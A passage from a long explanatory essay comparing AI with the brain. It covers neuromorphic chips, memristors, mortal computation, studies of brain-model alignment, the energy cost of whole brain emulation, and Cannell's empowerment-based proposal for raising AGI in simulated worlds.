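| Jetson Orin Nano | 400 million | 1 | 0.72 to 1.2 | 1.8 to 3 |
| Loihi 2, 24 chips | 370 million | 1 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
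| NorthPole, 84 cards and servers | 8 billion | 28 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| NorthPole, 16 cards only | 3 billion | 28 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| B200, GPU only | 32 billion | 512 | 0.15 | 0.005 |

With only 28 users, the 16 NorthPole cards came within a factor of two of what the B200 achieved with 512 users, even though NorthPole uses an older, 12-nanometre manufacturing process. Keeping the weights on the chip evidently removes most of the need for large batches, but it doesn't lower the energy per token below what a well-utilised GPU achieves.

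NorthPole still needs several users at once, for a different reason. Each token passes from card to card, and each user has only one token in progress at a time, so 28 users can keep only about a third of the 84 cards busy. That helps explain why the larger model did so much worse per weight. DeBole and colleagues could not just add users, because the cards must also store a running record of each conversation. When they doubled the conversation length, the maximum number of users fell to 14.

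### Results on SpiNNaker2

Scholze and colleagues tested single layers of ordinary neural networks on SpiNNaker2, an A100 and a Jetson, all using 8-bit numbers. The table gives the energy in millijoules for two layers of each type.

| Calculation | SpiNNaker2 | A100 | Jetson |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list of inputs times a grid of weights | 0.06 and 0.76 | 1.3 and 2.6 | 1.0 and 1.5 |
| Image filters | 2.2 and 2.3 | 7.0 and 4.6 | 3.8 and 2.6 |
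| Many lists of inputs times a grid of weights | 2.4 and 17 | 1.6 and 4.2 | 1.2 and 8.0 |

When a language model serves one user, it mostly multiplies a single list of numbers by a grid of numbers. SpiNNaker2 used 3.5 to 21 times less energy than the A100 for this operation. Batching multiplies many lists by the same grid, and for that SpiNNaker2 used 1.5 to 4 times more energy. It was also 9 to 720 times slower. The test favored SpiNNaker2 in one respect, because the layers were too small to keep an A100 busy for even a tenth of a millisecond.

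SpiNNaker2 uses about as much energy per arithmetic operation as a GPU. It peaks at 2.8 trillion operations per joule, while NorthPole and the Jetson both reach 2.7 trillion. SpiNNaker2 saves energy by moving less data and drawing little power between jobs.

SpiNNaker2 does better on networks that send signals only when a value has changed enough to matter. Scholze and colleagues report that a small language model of this type used 0.065 joules per run on SpiNNaker2 and 1.19 joules on an A100, although SpiNNaker2 took eight times as long. Training can also use less energy on SpiNNaker2. In *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024), one training step of a spiking network took 61 milliseconds at 0.45 watts, or 27 millijoules. An RTX 4070, a consumer GPU, took 6.6 milliseconds at 13.5 watts, or 89 millijoules, though other programs may have added slightly to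 its power use.

In another test, a spiking network with 7,859 neurons recognised hand gestures from a camera that reports only changes in the image. It was right 92% of the time after one second of input. Ordinary software was right 94% of the time when given whole gestures, which last six seconds on average. Raising a processor's voltage only when many spikes arrived cut energy use by 28%.

These figures mostly leave out the energy needed to move data on and off the chip. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that these transfers took 10 to 100 times more energy on a single-chip SpiNNaker2 system than on ordinary processors. A chip that stays loaded and reads its own sensors, as in a robot, would seldom use that extra energy.

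### The Cambridge memristor

Analogue hardware could in principle save more energy than these digital chips. Markovic and colleagues cite an estimate, based partly on simulation, that memristors could train networks using a hundredth of the energy a GPU needs. A large obstacle is that memristors vary. In most oxide memristors, the current flows through a thin filament that forms somewhat differently each time.

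In 2026, Babak Bakhit and colleagues at the University of Cambridge reported a memristor without filaments. It changes its resistance by raising or lowering an energy barrier inside a layer of modified hafnium oxide. According to New Atlas' *Brain-inspired chip could reduce AI energy use by 70%*, it switches with currents as low as 10⁻¹¹ amps, about a million times lower than in some older devices, and behaves much the same from cycle to cycle. It also holds hundreds of distinct levels, more than the 26 or so implied by the estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse.

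No AI model has run on this device, and the 70% in the headline is the researchers' projection. Changing a weight takes somewhere between femtojoules and picojoules, but a working system would also use energy in its converters and wiring. Making the device currently requires about 700 °C, which is too hot for standard chip manufacturing.

### Why GPUs still dominate

Variation matters because errors in a crossbar's memristors directly change its output. If the 40 µS memristor in the earlier example came out at 44 µS, a 10% error, the output would change from −5 to −5.8 µA, a 16% error. A network trained on a GPU and then copied onto such a crossbar may no longer work well.

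Training on the neuromorphic chip itself would avoid that problem, but the standard training method doesn't suit the hardware. It calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error. That calculation needs outputs that change smoothly, whereas a spike either happens or doesn't. Researchers have found ways round this, including the method tested on SpiNNaker2, but they have far less experience with them than with the standard method.

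Software is another weakness. SpiNNaker2's tools support only some types of network layers, and the gesture test had to stop after one second because the software ran out of room for spikes. Rhodes told Scallan that keeping data close to where the chip uses it limits which algorithms can run.

The most successful algorithms are also the ones that suit GPUs. Olin-Ammentorp uses researcher Sara Hooker's term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can succeed because it fits the machines already available. GPUs were good at large, regular multiplications, so researchers developed networks made of these operations.

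An algorithm designed for spikes can run poorly on an ordinary GPU. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compares a spiking language model with a version of GPT-2 of about the same size, with both running on such a GPU. The spiking model was four times slower and used roughly three times as much energy per token. Its developers would need a different chip to benefit from the spikes, but few companies will build one before there are popular models to run on it. The slow adoption of brain-like hardware is therefore only weak evidence that it is a bad idea.

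In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) want industry and universities to jointly fund that work. They point out that the energy used by chips built for dense arithmetic grows with the square of the number of neurons, while a brain's energy use grows in proportion to that number, because each neuron connects to a small fraction of the others.

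### Cheap memory may matter more than cheap arithmetic

Olin-Ammentorp thinks neuromorphic engineers should stop concentrating on making multiplication more energy-efficient, because chip companies are already working hard on that. He sees more promise in combining dense, inexpensive memory with computing, and in machines that learn where they are deployed. He also wants engineers to avoid converting between analogue and digital signals.

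NorthPole shows why memory is the harder problem. It uses static memory, which is fast but needs six transistors per bit and has hardly shrunk in recent generations of chips. Each NorthPole chip holds 224 megabytes, so the 8-billion-weight model needed 84 of them. A single H100 has 80 gigabytes of slower memory. Storing 59 terabytes, the low estimate for a brain, would take about 260,000 NorthPole cards drawing 13 megawatts. H100s with the same total memory would draw about half a megawatt, not counting their servers.

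Like the brain, NorthPole keeps its memory next to its computing, but that memory is smaller and faster than the brain's. Each chip can read 13 terabytes a second, enough to read its whole memory about 58,000 times, whereas an average synapse is active less than once a second. Cannell's argument supports a huge, slow memory with computing spread throughout it, but nobody yet sells memory dense and cheap enough to build one.

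Learning in place would save energy by avoiding repeated training runs. It would also suit robots and sensors outside data centres, where they meet conditions their makers did not expect.

### Dendrites and the cost of communication

Copying the brain more closely can also reduce how much data a network has to move. An ordinary artificial neuron adds up all its weighted inputs and then applies one nonlinear function, σ, a rule that makes the output more than a simple sum. A real neuron's dendrites process groups of inputs separately before the cell combines them. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, modelled a neuron with *K* branches as

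*h* = σ(**w**₁·**x** + *b*₁) + … + σ(**w***ₖ*·**x** + *bₖ*),

where **x** is the list of inputs, and each branch has its own weights **w** and constant *b*. The neuron sends on only the total, *h*.

A layer of *D* such neurons, each with *K* branches and fed by *D* others, has *KD*² weights. To keep the number of weights the same as in an ordinary network, the designer has to divide the number of neurons by √*K*, which halves it with 4 branches and quarters it with 16.

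Wu and colleagues trained dendritic and ordinary networks on ImageNet. With equal numbers of weights, the dendritic networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones as long as they had at least a quarter as many neurons. The result held when the researchers removed 85% of the weights. Dendrites let each layer send far fewer numbers to the next, but they did not make the networks better at learning, as some earlier research had suggested they would.

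That could save a lot of energy, because adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 million. But Wu and colleagues tested software and estimated how much data would move. They did not measure a chip's energy use. The dendritic networks also don't reduce the number of weights. When a GPU generates text for a single user, most of the data it moves is weights, so dendrites would not help much. They should help more when a network passes large amounts of data between layers, as image networks do. A designer could also use them on an ordinary GPU, which would make the AI's algorithms a little more brain-like without changing its hardware.

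### Mortal computation

Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware. Every chip of a given model follows instructions identically, so a trained network can run on another machine if the first one breaks. In a 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, pointed out that this reliability takes a great deal of energy and proposed giving it up. A network could instead learn on cheap analogue hardware, adjusting to the slight differences between its parts. He called this mortal computation, because the weights would be useless on any other machine and the knowledge would die with the hardware. He thought it might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

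For example, a network trained on the faulty crossbar with the 44 µS memristor would adjust its other weights to make up for the error. Copying those weights to a perfect crossbar would introduce a new error. A second machine can still acquire the knowledge by learning to give the same answers as the first, but this takes time and the copy is inexact.

An analogue machine that ran an agent on 20 watts instead of 1 kilowatt would save about 8.6 megawatt-hours a year. If every machine needed its own training run of 1,000 megawatt-hours, it would take more than a century to save the energy used in training. If a machine could learn on the 22 megawatt-hours that a person uses in 25 years, it would take less than three years. Mortal hardware therefore makes sense only with a learning method far more efficient than today's, or for small networks that take little energy to train.

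This is a problem for Cannell's forecast, because he expects AGI to have brain-like hardware and also to copy whole minds and share parts of them. Digital chips that compute near their memory, like NorthPole, allow both, but without the extra energy savings of analogue parts. If companies did turn to mortal hardware, each machine would have to be trained separately, and AGI would learn more like people do.

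## Is AI software becoming more like the brain?

Engineers can make AI software more brain-like without changing the chips it runs on, and Cannell thinks they already have. In *Brain Efficiency*, he treats the dominance of deep learning as strong evidence that engineering converges on the brain's solutions. The evidence for this is mixed. Artificial networks come to represent pictures and sentences somewhat as brains do, but in most studies this similarity stops growing once models are moderately capable, and we can infer little from it about how either system learns.

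### Edge detectors

The best-known similarity is in early vision. Cells in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, respond to edges at a particular angle in a small part of the scene. An image network starts with random weights and isn't programmed to detect edges, but if each unit receives input from only a small patch of the picture, the first layer typically learns similar edge detectors. According to Cannell, this happens so reliably that a network without them often has a bug. He adds that some networks develop two separate processing streams, as the visual cortex does, and groups of units that specialise in particular categories of object.

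A theory called sparse coding explains the edge detectors. Natural pictures consist largely of smooth surfaces with edges between them, so a large set of edge detectors can describe almost any patch with only a few of them active. The edge detectors shared by brains and networks are good evidence that evolution and training can find the same solution to the same problem. They are weaker evidence that a shortage of energy causes the similarity, because networks learn edge detectors even when their training doesn't reward saving energy.

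### How researchers compare a network with a brain

For later stages of processing, researchers test how well a network's activity predicts a brain's. They show the same pictures to a network and to a person in a scanner, which measures changes in blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The network's activity goes into a table *X*, with a row for each picture and a column for each artificial neuron. The recordings go into a table *Y*, with the same rows and a column for each voxel. The researchers then find the table of weights *W* that makes this sum as small as possible:

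‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

The first term is the total squared error in predicting each voxel from a weighted sum of the network's activity. The second term penalises large weights so that the fit doesn't just match noise in the recordings, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Next, they use *W* to predict the recordings for pictures they left out of the fit. The score is the correlation *R* between prediction and recording, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Because recordings are noisy, even a perfect model would score below 1, so many researchers divide the score by a ceiling, such as how well other people's brain activity predicts the same recordings. If a model scores 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.4, the adjusted score is 0.5.

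A high score means the network's activity contains much of the same information as the brain's, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The network may have produced it by quite different steps.

### Do better vision models predict the brain better?

*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for convergence. The researchers trained versions of DINOv3, an image network that learns without labels, and compared them with brain recordings from people looking at photographs. Training raised the average similarity score across voxels from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. The network's early layers best matched the brain's earliest responses, and its late layers matched later ones. Models also came to match sensory regions early in training and the prefrontal cortex,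 at the front of the brain, much later.

Larger models scored slightly higher. The average rose from 0.096 for a model with 21 million weights to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. Most of the gain was in higher regions of the cortex, with little in the primary visual cortex.

Studies of the visual areas of monkeys suggest that the similarity has a limit. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 image networks and fitted curves to their scores. If *C* is the computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the curves are

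neural score = 0.48 − 0.55*C*^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4*C*^(−0.06).

The behavioural score measures whether a network confuses the same objects as monkeys and people do. If the curves hold, increasing the computing from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations would raise the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.60, but the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.46. The neural score would never exceed 0.48, however much further training the network received.

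*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found that similarity to the brain can even fall as networks become more accurate. More accurate networks were better at predicting neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys, but only up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the photograph-labelling test. Networks at that level explained about half of the variation in the neurons' activity, and more accurate ones did worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that labels photographs better than people do, was no more similar to the monkey brain than a small network from 2019.

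To find out why, Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object. The most accurate networks relied increasingly on other features, such as background textures and watermarks. A network can therefore make human-like mistakes while using different parts of the picture. When the researchers trained networks to use the features people had marked, the networks' similarity to the monkey neurons rose again. So engineers can build networks with brain-like vision, but maximising accuracy doesn't reliably produce it.

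### Do better language models predict the brain better?

Language models follow a similar pattern. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models at 34 points during training on 300 billion tokens. The models' ability to predict activity in the brain's language regions rose steeply until about 8 billion tokens and then stayed level. It rose mainly as the models learned grammar. Their world knowledge and reasoning kept improving for the rest of training, but their predictions of brain activity did not. The models also became worse at predicting which words slow human readers down.

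Larger language models predict brain activity better only up to a point. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) used recordings of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion weights predicted brain activity about as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 to 1.5 billion did clearly worse. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), based on 112 listeners in three languages, also reports no systematic gain between about 7 and 14 billion weights.

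Earlier studies often found that alignment with the brain improved steadily with model size. Some of this improvement may have come from the method, because a larger model has more artificial neurons, which gives the regression more variables. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that controlling for this can shrink or even reverse the advantage of larger models.

Other results favour convergence. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 language models with the brain responses of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. The order of a model's layers matched the order of the brain's responses, but only in larger models. The match grew stronger when the models could read more of the preceding text.

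None of these language studies tested a model close to the best systems of 2026. The largest model in AlKhamissi and colleagues' study had 6.9 billion weights. The scores may also have stayed level because of the part of the brain studied. A model that gets better at reasoning might become more like regions outside the language network, which AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest testing next.

### Can a model score well for shallow reasons?

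In an influential study, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the language model GPT2-XL accounted for all the explainable variation in one set of brain recordings. They concluded that AI was "rapidly converging" on designs that capture key aspects of human language processing. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the study's three data sets and found a flaw in its test.

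Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. The original study shuffled the sentences before choosing which ones to leave out for testing, so many test sentences came from the same passages as sentences used in the fit. Hadidi and colleagues built a model that uses no information about language and only gives neighbouring sentences similar codes. It predicted the recordings about as well as GPT2-XL, or better. In one data set it accounted for over 80% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained, and in another for nearly all of it.

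When Hadidi and colleagues left out whole passages instead, the language-free model scored zero and GPT2-XL kept part of its score. But simple facts, such as a word's position and how fast the words arrive, still predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did. These facts also fully accounted for the scores of untrained models. Some researchers had taken those scores as a sign that the transformer, the standard design for language models, is naturally brain-like. Hadidi and colleagues stress that many other studies avoid these mistakes.

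The scores also barely distinguish between designs. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with recordings from ten people watching short videos. Models with very different designs and training tied for first place, and the best predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. The researchers then measured how each brain region's activity relates to activity in all the others. This pattern was very similar from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce it.

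*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) used the strictest test. It required a language model to pass four kinds of check at once, and none of 146 comparisons succeeded. The study has a single author and relatively few recordings suitable for all the checks, so it doesn't rule out a similarity.

Some of the similarity between language models and the brain holds up under further testing. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that it remains after researchers reduce the models' activity to fewer dimensions, and that it depends on training with human language. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained language models to predict brain activity less accurately. Those models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that had kept the similarity. Useful knowledge of language and similarity to the brain therefore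 seem to overlap.

The overlap may consist mostly of what words mean and how people use them. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports clear similarity between language models and the brain in Mandarin, English and French. But neither the models' next-word predictions nor the way they compress information explained which layers matched the brain best. Two systems that learn the same languages can develop similar representations of meaning even if they use different methods.

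### Sparse models and 4-bit numbers

Sparsity is a better example of the convergence Cannell predicts, because it comes from pressure to save resources. Many recent language models use a design called mixture of experts, in which part of each layer is divided into blocks of weights called experts, and a small router network picks a few of them for each token. If a layer has 128 experts and the router picks 8, that part of the layer does a sixteenth of the arithmetic it would do using all of them. The brain is sparse too, because the cortex has only enough energy for a small fraction of its neurons to signal strongly at once.

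Neurons fall silent individually, while a model switches large blocks on or off, which suits a GPU because it can read each active block in long runs. Batching also removes some of the benefit of sparsity. Suppose 100 users' tokens pass through the layer together and each is routed to 8 of the 128 experts at random. The chance that a given expert goes unused is (1 − 8/128)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so the chip has to fetch nearly all of them. The model still saves arithmetic, but it reads most of its memory, which a brain never does in so short a time.

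The numerical precision of neural networks has also moved closer to the brain's. Networks once typically used 32-bit numbers, but developers now often run them with 4-bit weights, which have 16 possible values and are about as precise as the strength of a synapse. Engineers adopted smaller numbers because a 4-bit weight needs a quarter of the memory and data movement of a 16-bit one. They usually train at higher precision and compress the model afterwards, whereas a synapse learns and operates at the same limited precision.

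Compressing a model doesn't make its internal activity any more like the brain's. Oota and colleagues found that most compression methods left the brain-prediction score almost unchanged, and one widely used method lowered it. The compressed models became worse at grammar and at following a discourse even when their score didn't fall, which is another sign that the score misses differences that matter for language.

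### Differences in how networks learn

Standard training uses backpropagation, which compares the network's output for an example with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Doing this exactly requires storing the activity of every unit and using the same weights in both directions. But synapses carry signals mainly one way, and there is no obvious way for a neuron to receive information about the strengths of synapses further along the path. Researchers have proposed ways brains might approximate backpropagation, but haven't established that brains do so.

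Language models also store recent text very differently than the brain does. Through a mechanism called attention, a transformer compares each new token with a stored record of every earlier one, which can cover a whole book. A person who has read the same book remembers the gist and a few exact phrases. An older type of model, the recurrent network, is closer to human memory because it carries forward a summary of fixed size. Yet Hadidi and colleagues found that transformers didn't consistently predict brain activity better than recurrent networks, so the scores can't be used to determine which kind of memory the brain uses.

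Other differences come from the way companies use digital computers. A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, and thousands of copies can share them. Most models also stop learning before anyone uses them, while people learn as they go. Companies can test a fixed model once and then run it for millions of users, so they have commercial reasons to keep an efficient AI unlike a brain in these respects.

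Byrnes and Cannell both think that the cortex and its supporting structures form a system that can learn almost anything from suitable input, but they disagree about how much its learning algorithm differs from deep learning. Byrnes thinks it is fundamentally different from deep learning's multiplications, simple nonlinear functions and gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce error). He declined to say how, because he thought the information could be dangerous, and he acknowledged that this gave others no reason to believe him. He thinks many of their other disagreements follow from this one, including how many GPUs human-level AI will need and how suddenly it will arrive.

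Cannell answered that deep learning already has a complete set of tools, since language models also use operations such as normalisation. He said that what matters is what people build with those tools. But he expects researchers to find better methods than today's language models and to learn more from the brain.

Cannell's answer doesn't settle the question. Tools that can express any computation can express countless algorithms besides the brain's, so having them doesn't show that current training resembles the brain's. Brain-prediction scores don't help much either, because they compare what two systems know after learning. The best available clue is that children need thousands of times fewer words than language models to learn language. We would expect this if Byrnes is right, although inherited brain structure might also explain some of the children's advantage.

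### Are the similarities independent evidence?

Artificial neural networks resemble the brain partly because their designers copied it, so the resemblance is much weaker evidence that few other designs work than it would be if the two had developed independently. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition for years, copy the visual system's arrangement of layers in which each unit responds to only part of the image. According to *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), a primer for biologists, a network can take inspiration from biology and match human performance without being a good model of how the brain does a task.

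The features that engineers copied from the brain are therefore weak evidence of convergence. As Cannell points out, these features also survived decades of competition with other approaches to AI. That is stronger evidence, although they had an advantage because GPUs are good at the arithmetic they need. Features that networks learned for themselves, such as edge detectors, are better evidence, and so is the order in which DINOv3 came to match different brain regions.

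Even these similarities may come from shared experience. Raugel and colleagues trained identical vision models on everyday photographs, satellite images and microscope images of cells, and the everyday photographs produced the most brain-like results. Language models learn from text that people wrote. A system may resemble a brain because it learned about the same world, regardless of how much power it uses.

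### What the best systems of 2026 show

The most capable AI systems in 2026 are large neural networks running on GPUs and similar digital accelerators in data centres. This hardware has little in common with a brain, even if the algorithms resemble it in some ways.

People disagree about whether any of these systems already counts as AGI, partly because they define it differently. A definition based on hard exams and puzzles is much easier to meet than one that requires a system to do almost any intellectual job, learning what it needs along the way. If one of today's systems qualifies, AGI did not need brain-like hardware. If none does, the missing ability could be one that brains have, such as learning continuously from a few examples. Today's systems already do a wide range of intellectual work without brain-like chips.

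This outcome fits Cannell's forecast that the first AGI would run on GPUs, and is evidence only against the claim that AGI must have brain-like hardware from the start. We can infer little from it about the most efficient later machines, because electricity is still too cheap to determine which chips companies buy.

Sparse experts and 4-bit weights are better clues to what engineers will do as energy becomes more important. Both make software more like the brain, and both run well on GPUs. Engineers may therefore be able to adopt many of the brain's energy-saving methods separately, while keeping exact copying, shared weights and long verbatim memory, which are useful and which brains can't provide.

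## Would an efficient AGI be a brain emulation or have a human-like mind?

Copying a brain and building a machine on its principles take different kinds of knowledge. According to Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, researchers who want to copy a brain need a database of its parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. They don't need to know how the parts produce intelligence, though they need some understanding to decide which data to collect. Engineers who build a new machine have to know which features of the brain matter, but they can leave out the rest.

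An emulation also has to behave like the original for the same reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. By this standard, a language model trained on human writing is not an emulation of anybody, even if it sounds human.

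### How much detail does an emulation need?

Nobody knows how much of the brain's biology an emulation has to include. That depends on whether the brain has what physicists call scale separation, where large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details of small-scale events. A programmer can emulate an old computer from its bits, without modelling the currents in its transistors. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so predicting the large swirls means calculating the small ones too.

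Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several levels of detail at which a brain emulation might stop. The coarsest, which they consider less likely, is the minicolumn, a small group of neighbouring neurons in the cortex. A finer model might replace the chemistry inside each synapse with a simple rule for the synapse's strength and effect. A still finer one could track concentrations of molecules, and the most detailed would follow every atom. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small events sometimes matter. But the brain works despite its noise, so an emulation whose errors are smaller than that noise might be good enough.

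How much detail an emulation needs also depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to preserve a relative needs an emulation with the relative's memories and skills. An employer needs only the range of behaviour and learning typical of people, which is easier to achieve and closer to what AGI means.

### The energy cost of detail

Sandberg gives figures that allow a rough estimate of the power an emulation would need. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, the standard detailed description of a spike, tracks the voltage across a piece of membrane and the opening and closing of its channels. It takes about 1,200 floating-point operations for each millisecond of activity, or 1.2 million a second. Suppose that an emulation runs this model separately for every synapse, with 8,000 synapses on each of 86 billion neurons:

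- 8,000 × 8.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁴ compartments;
- 7 × 10¹⁴ × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations a second;
- 8 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹² operations per joule ≈ 800 megawatts.

The assumed 10¹² operations per joule is about a third of the H100's peak efficiency in eight-bit arithmetic, and is optimistic for equations that need more precise numbers. Even so, the emulation would use as much power as a large power station produces, while a brain uses 20 watts.

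Simpler neuron models need far less computation. One by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reproduces the timing of spikes without calculating the currents behind them, and takes 13 operations to simulate each millisecond. A designer can also treat each neuron as a single unit.

| What the emulation calculates | Operations a second | Power for arithmetic | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
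| Hodgkin-Huxley model at every synapse | 8 × 10²⁰ | 800 megawatts | 40 million times |
| Izhikevich model at every synapse | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 9 megawatts | 450,000 times |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, once per neuron | 10¹⁷ | 100 kilowatts | 5,000 times |
| Izhikevich model, once per neuron | 10¹⁵ | 1.1 kilowatts | 55 times |

The more exactly a digital machine imitates biology, the less of biology's efficiency it keeps. Ions cross a membrane without any calculation, but a computer simulating them has to calculate each step, which uses energy. The last row of the table is close to both Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing and Cannell's estimate of 1 kilowatt per agent, but only because it leaves out nearly everything that happens inside a neuron.

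Sandberg used the Hodgkin-Huxley figure to argue that synapses are fairly efficient. At the Landauer limit, 20 watts can erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, which is about 8 bits for each operation in the most detailed emulation. (Sandberg got about 17 because he used too low a value for the limit.) If each operation erased a 32-bit number, even a conventional computer running at the limit would need about 80 watts.

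His second estimate suggests that the brain is far less efficient. In one mathematical model of a spiking network, each spike destroys about one bit of information about the network's earlier state. If 10¹¹ neurons each fire once a second, the minimum power is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, nearly 11 orders of magnitude below what the brain uses. So the brain looks close to maximally efficient if every ion current counts as computation, but not if only the spikes do.

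### Simulations so far

Real simulations of detailed neurons have used much more energy than the table suggests. *Information thermodynamics* puts the power of the Blue Brain Project's supercomputer at about 400 kilowatts. Stiefel and Coggan used a lower figure, but even that scales up to about 7 × 10¹³ watts for simulating 86 billion neurons at full speed, nearly 100,000 times the 800 megawatts calculated above. The simulation included more biology than the calculation does, and its supercomputer performed far fewer operations per joule than a modern GPU.

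Simulations with simpler neurons have come much further. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single GPU can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, and models of the whole fruit fly brain reproduce the known behaviour of some of its circuits. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, which would use about 30 microwatts in total at the human average of 0.23 billionths of a watt per neuron. A data-centre GPU draws hundreds of watts, though such a small network would leave most of the chip idle. Large GPU clusters have run simulations that approach the human brain in size, with much simplified neurons.

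The main hardware limits on emulating mammal-sized brains are now memory and the connections between chips, rather than arithmetic. Storing one byte for each of 7 × 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 8,600 H100s, which together draw 6 megawatts at full power. The least compute-intensive emulation in the table needs only about a kilowatt for its arithmetic, so almost all of its energy would go to storing and moving synaptic strengths.

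Lack of data is a more basic problem. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, but nobody has recorded every spike from nearly all the neurons of any animal. In mice, they can record from about a million cortical neurons at once, but the method is too slow to resolve individual spikes. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or which chemicals change its behaviour, and most models leave out the slower chemical signals that adjust whole regions of the brain. The first complete wiring diagram, of a tiny worm, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

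### Hanson's economic case for emulations

The best-known economic argument for emulations is about copying workers and has little to do with energy. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argued that companies could scan a few hundred of the most productive people and run as many copies as they liked. The copies would already be trained, and employers would know their abilities from experience. Hanson expected competition among the copies to push wages down to roughly the cost of running one, and the economy to double every month or so.

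His argument depends on being able to copy a working mind without first understanding it. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) similarly describes emulation as a route to software intelligence that may not require understanding intelligence.

Whether an emulation would be profitable still depends on how much power it draws. At Epoch AI's figure of $8,500 a year per kilowatt of data-centre equipment, a 100-kilowatt emulation would cost $850,000 a year, more than all but the best-paid workers earn. A one-kilowatt emulation would be cheap, but only if many copies shared the memory that holds their synapses. Identical copies can share it at first, but their synapses diverge as they learn different things, and the operator then has to store the differences or stop the copies from learning.

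Emulations also have to compete with AI that engineers build from scratch. Sandberg thought emulation made sense if people couldn't find another way to achieve AI or wanted a particular person's qualities. The first reason has become much weaker, because AI systems that don't copy anyone's brain already do a wide range of intellectual work. An efficient AGI is therefore unlikely to be an emulation, unless researchers discover that very simple models of neurons are enough to emulate a brain.

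### Cannell's proposal to raise AGI in simulated worlds

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Cannell argues that AGI will resemble people "in essence, not details", which is a weaker claim than predicting a brain emulation. He thinks a learning system's goals, design and experience determine what it becomes. Capable learners will have similar goals at first, because knowledge and resources help with almost any aim. The brain's efficiency shows which designs work. AGI's experience will be human, because it will learn from human language and culture. He expects it to share many of our cognitive biases, but to have little use for most of our reflexes or for emotions such as jealousy.

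Cannell's early goal for agents is empowerment, which roughly means having many options. Researchers measure it by how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens next. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has log₂ 8, or 3, bits of empowerment, and one that can't affect anything has none. Seeking empowerment gives a young agent a reason to explore and learn, but an adult agent that still sought only its own empowerment would be dangerous. Cannell therefore wants agents to start out selfish and gradually come to care about empowering others.

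Cannell thinks evolution solved a version of this problem when it gave people love and empathy. A brain learns the concept of another person's wishes during childhood, and the neurons that represent it could be almost anywhere, so genes can't specify in advance which ones to connect to the brain's motivations. He suggests that the older parts of the brain contain crude built-in detectors for such concepts. When a learned circuit becomes active at the same times as a crude detector, the brain connects the two, and the better circuit takes over. He calls this correlation-guided proxy matching.

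Engineers could do the same with less guesswork by training one generation of agents, finding the circuits that represent other agents' goals, and building trimmed copies of those circuits into the next generation as its detectors.

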